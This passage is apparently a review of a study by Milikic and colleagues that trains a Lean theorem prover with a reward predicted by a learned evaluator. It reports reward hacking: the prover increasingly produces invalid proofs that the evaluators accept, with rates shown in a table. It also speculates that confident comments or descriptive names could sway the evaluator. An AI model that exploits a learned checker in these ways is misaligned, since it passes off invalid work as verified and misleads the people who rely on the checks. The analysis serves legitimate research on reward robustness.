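One epoch is enough to show that a predicted reward can train a prover, but the comparison between rewards is less certain. Milikic and colleagues trained the prover twice with the mixed reward and once with each of the others. The variation they report comes from testing the same trained prover several times, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. On 488 problems, the gaps of 0.2 points at pass@1 and 1.1 points at pass@32 are about one problem and five problems. The results support the claim that the mixed reward does about as well as Lean's, but not the claim that it preserves pass@32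 better.

A longer run might also end differently, because the prover can learn to write invalid proofs that the evaluator accepts. One epoch took about 170 steps. Milikic and colleagues continued three runs to step 250 and used Lean to find out how many invalid proofs each evaluator accepted:

| Evaluator used with Lean | Step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage evaluator | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% |
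| 8B classifier alone | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% |
| ModernBERT | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The two-stage evaluator performed best, but its error rate was still rising at the end. Lean's result overrides some of these errors. About 16% of invalid proofs would have earned a reward at step 250 if the proofs that Lean had not reached were typical, but they may not be, since slow proofs are more likely to be among them. Milikic and colleagues tested the provers on miniF2F only after one epoch, so it's unclear whether the later errors reduced the scores.

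Some evaluator errors also affect training more than others. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are invalid. Lean would reject them all, and the problem would have no effect on training. If the evaluator accepts one, that attempt gets a weight of about +2.65 and the others get about −0.38, so training strongly reinforces an invalid proof. Milikic and colleagues chose problems that the prover could sometimes solve, which should make such cases less common.

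They suggest that developers could use the Lean verdicts collected during training to update the evaluator between training cycles, but they have not tried this.

The computing time needed to train the evaluators may limit the use of such rewards. Training took about 740 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, and the mixed reward saves about 130 hours per epoch, so it takes about six runs of this size to recover the training time. The savings may be smaller for developers with more CPUs for running Lean. Milikic and colleagues used 64 Lean workers, while Kimina-Prover's developers reported using 640 CPU cores for verification.

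### Why the mixed reward is not purely formal

Both stages of the evaluator started from Qwen3, which acquired general knowledge in pretraining. When either stage judges a proof, the reward depends on that stage's weights as well as on the proof and the formal environment. So the objection that a reward "depends only on the corrected proof c′ and E", whatever language Lean's messages are in, doesn't hold for these predictions.

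The influence has a limit, however. If the evaluator always agreed with Lean, its reward would contain no information beyond Lean's verdict, no matter how it reached its answers. Only the disagreements can add anything. On the benchmark, the evaluator wrongly rejects 2.6% of valid programs and wrongly accepts 18.8% of invalid ones. With h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no event of probability p, the most that a prediction can add to the verdict is, on average,

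0.408 × h(0.026) + 0.592 × h(0.188) ≈ 0.48 bits.

Most of this is probably about Lean. Accepting `orderOf_conj` reflects familiarity with how mathematicians name lemmas, which Qwen3 could have learned from Lean code and documentation before it was trained as an evaluator.

Ordinary English can reach the reward more directly through comments. Lean ignores them when it checks a proof, but both stages of the evaluator receive the program as raw text. A confident comment above a doubtful step might make the evaluator more likely to predict "valid", and reinforcement learning would then favour proofs with such comments. Descriptive names for variables and auxiliary facts could have a similar effect.

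Milikic and colleagues do not report testing this, but it would be easy to test on their benchmark. Removing the comments in a proof and consistently renaming its variables and auxiliary facts should not change whether Lean accepts it. If these edits changed the evaluator's verdicts, the reward would depend on English that has no formal meaning. Training a second evaluator on the same programs from random weights would help show how much of that dependence came from pretraining.
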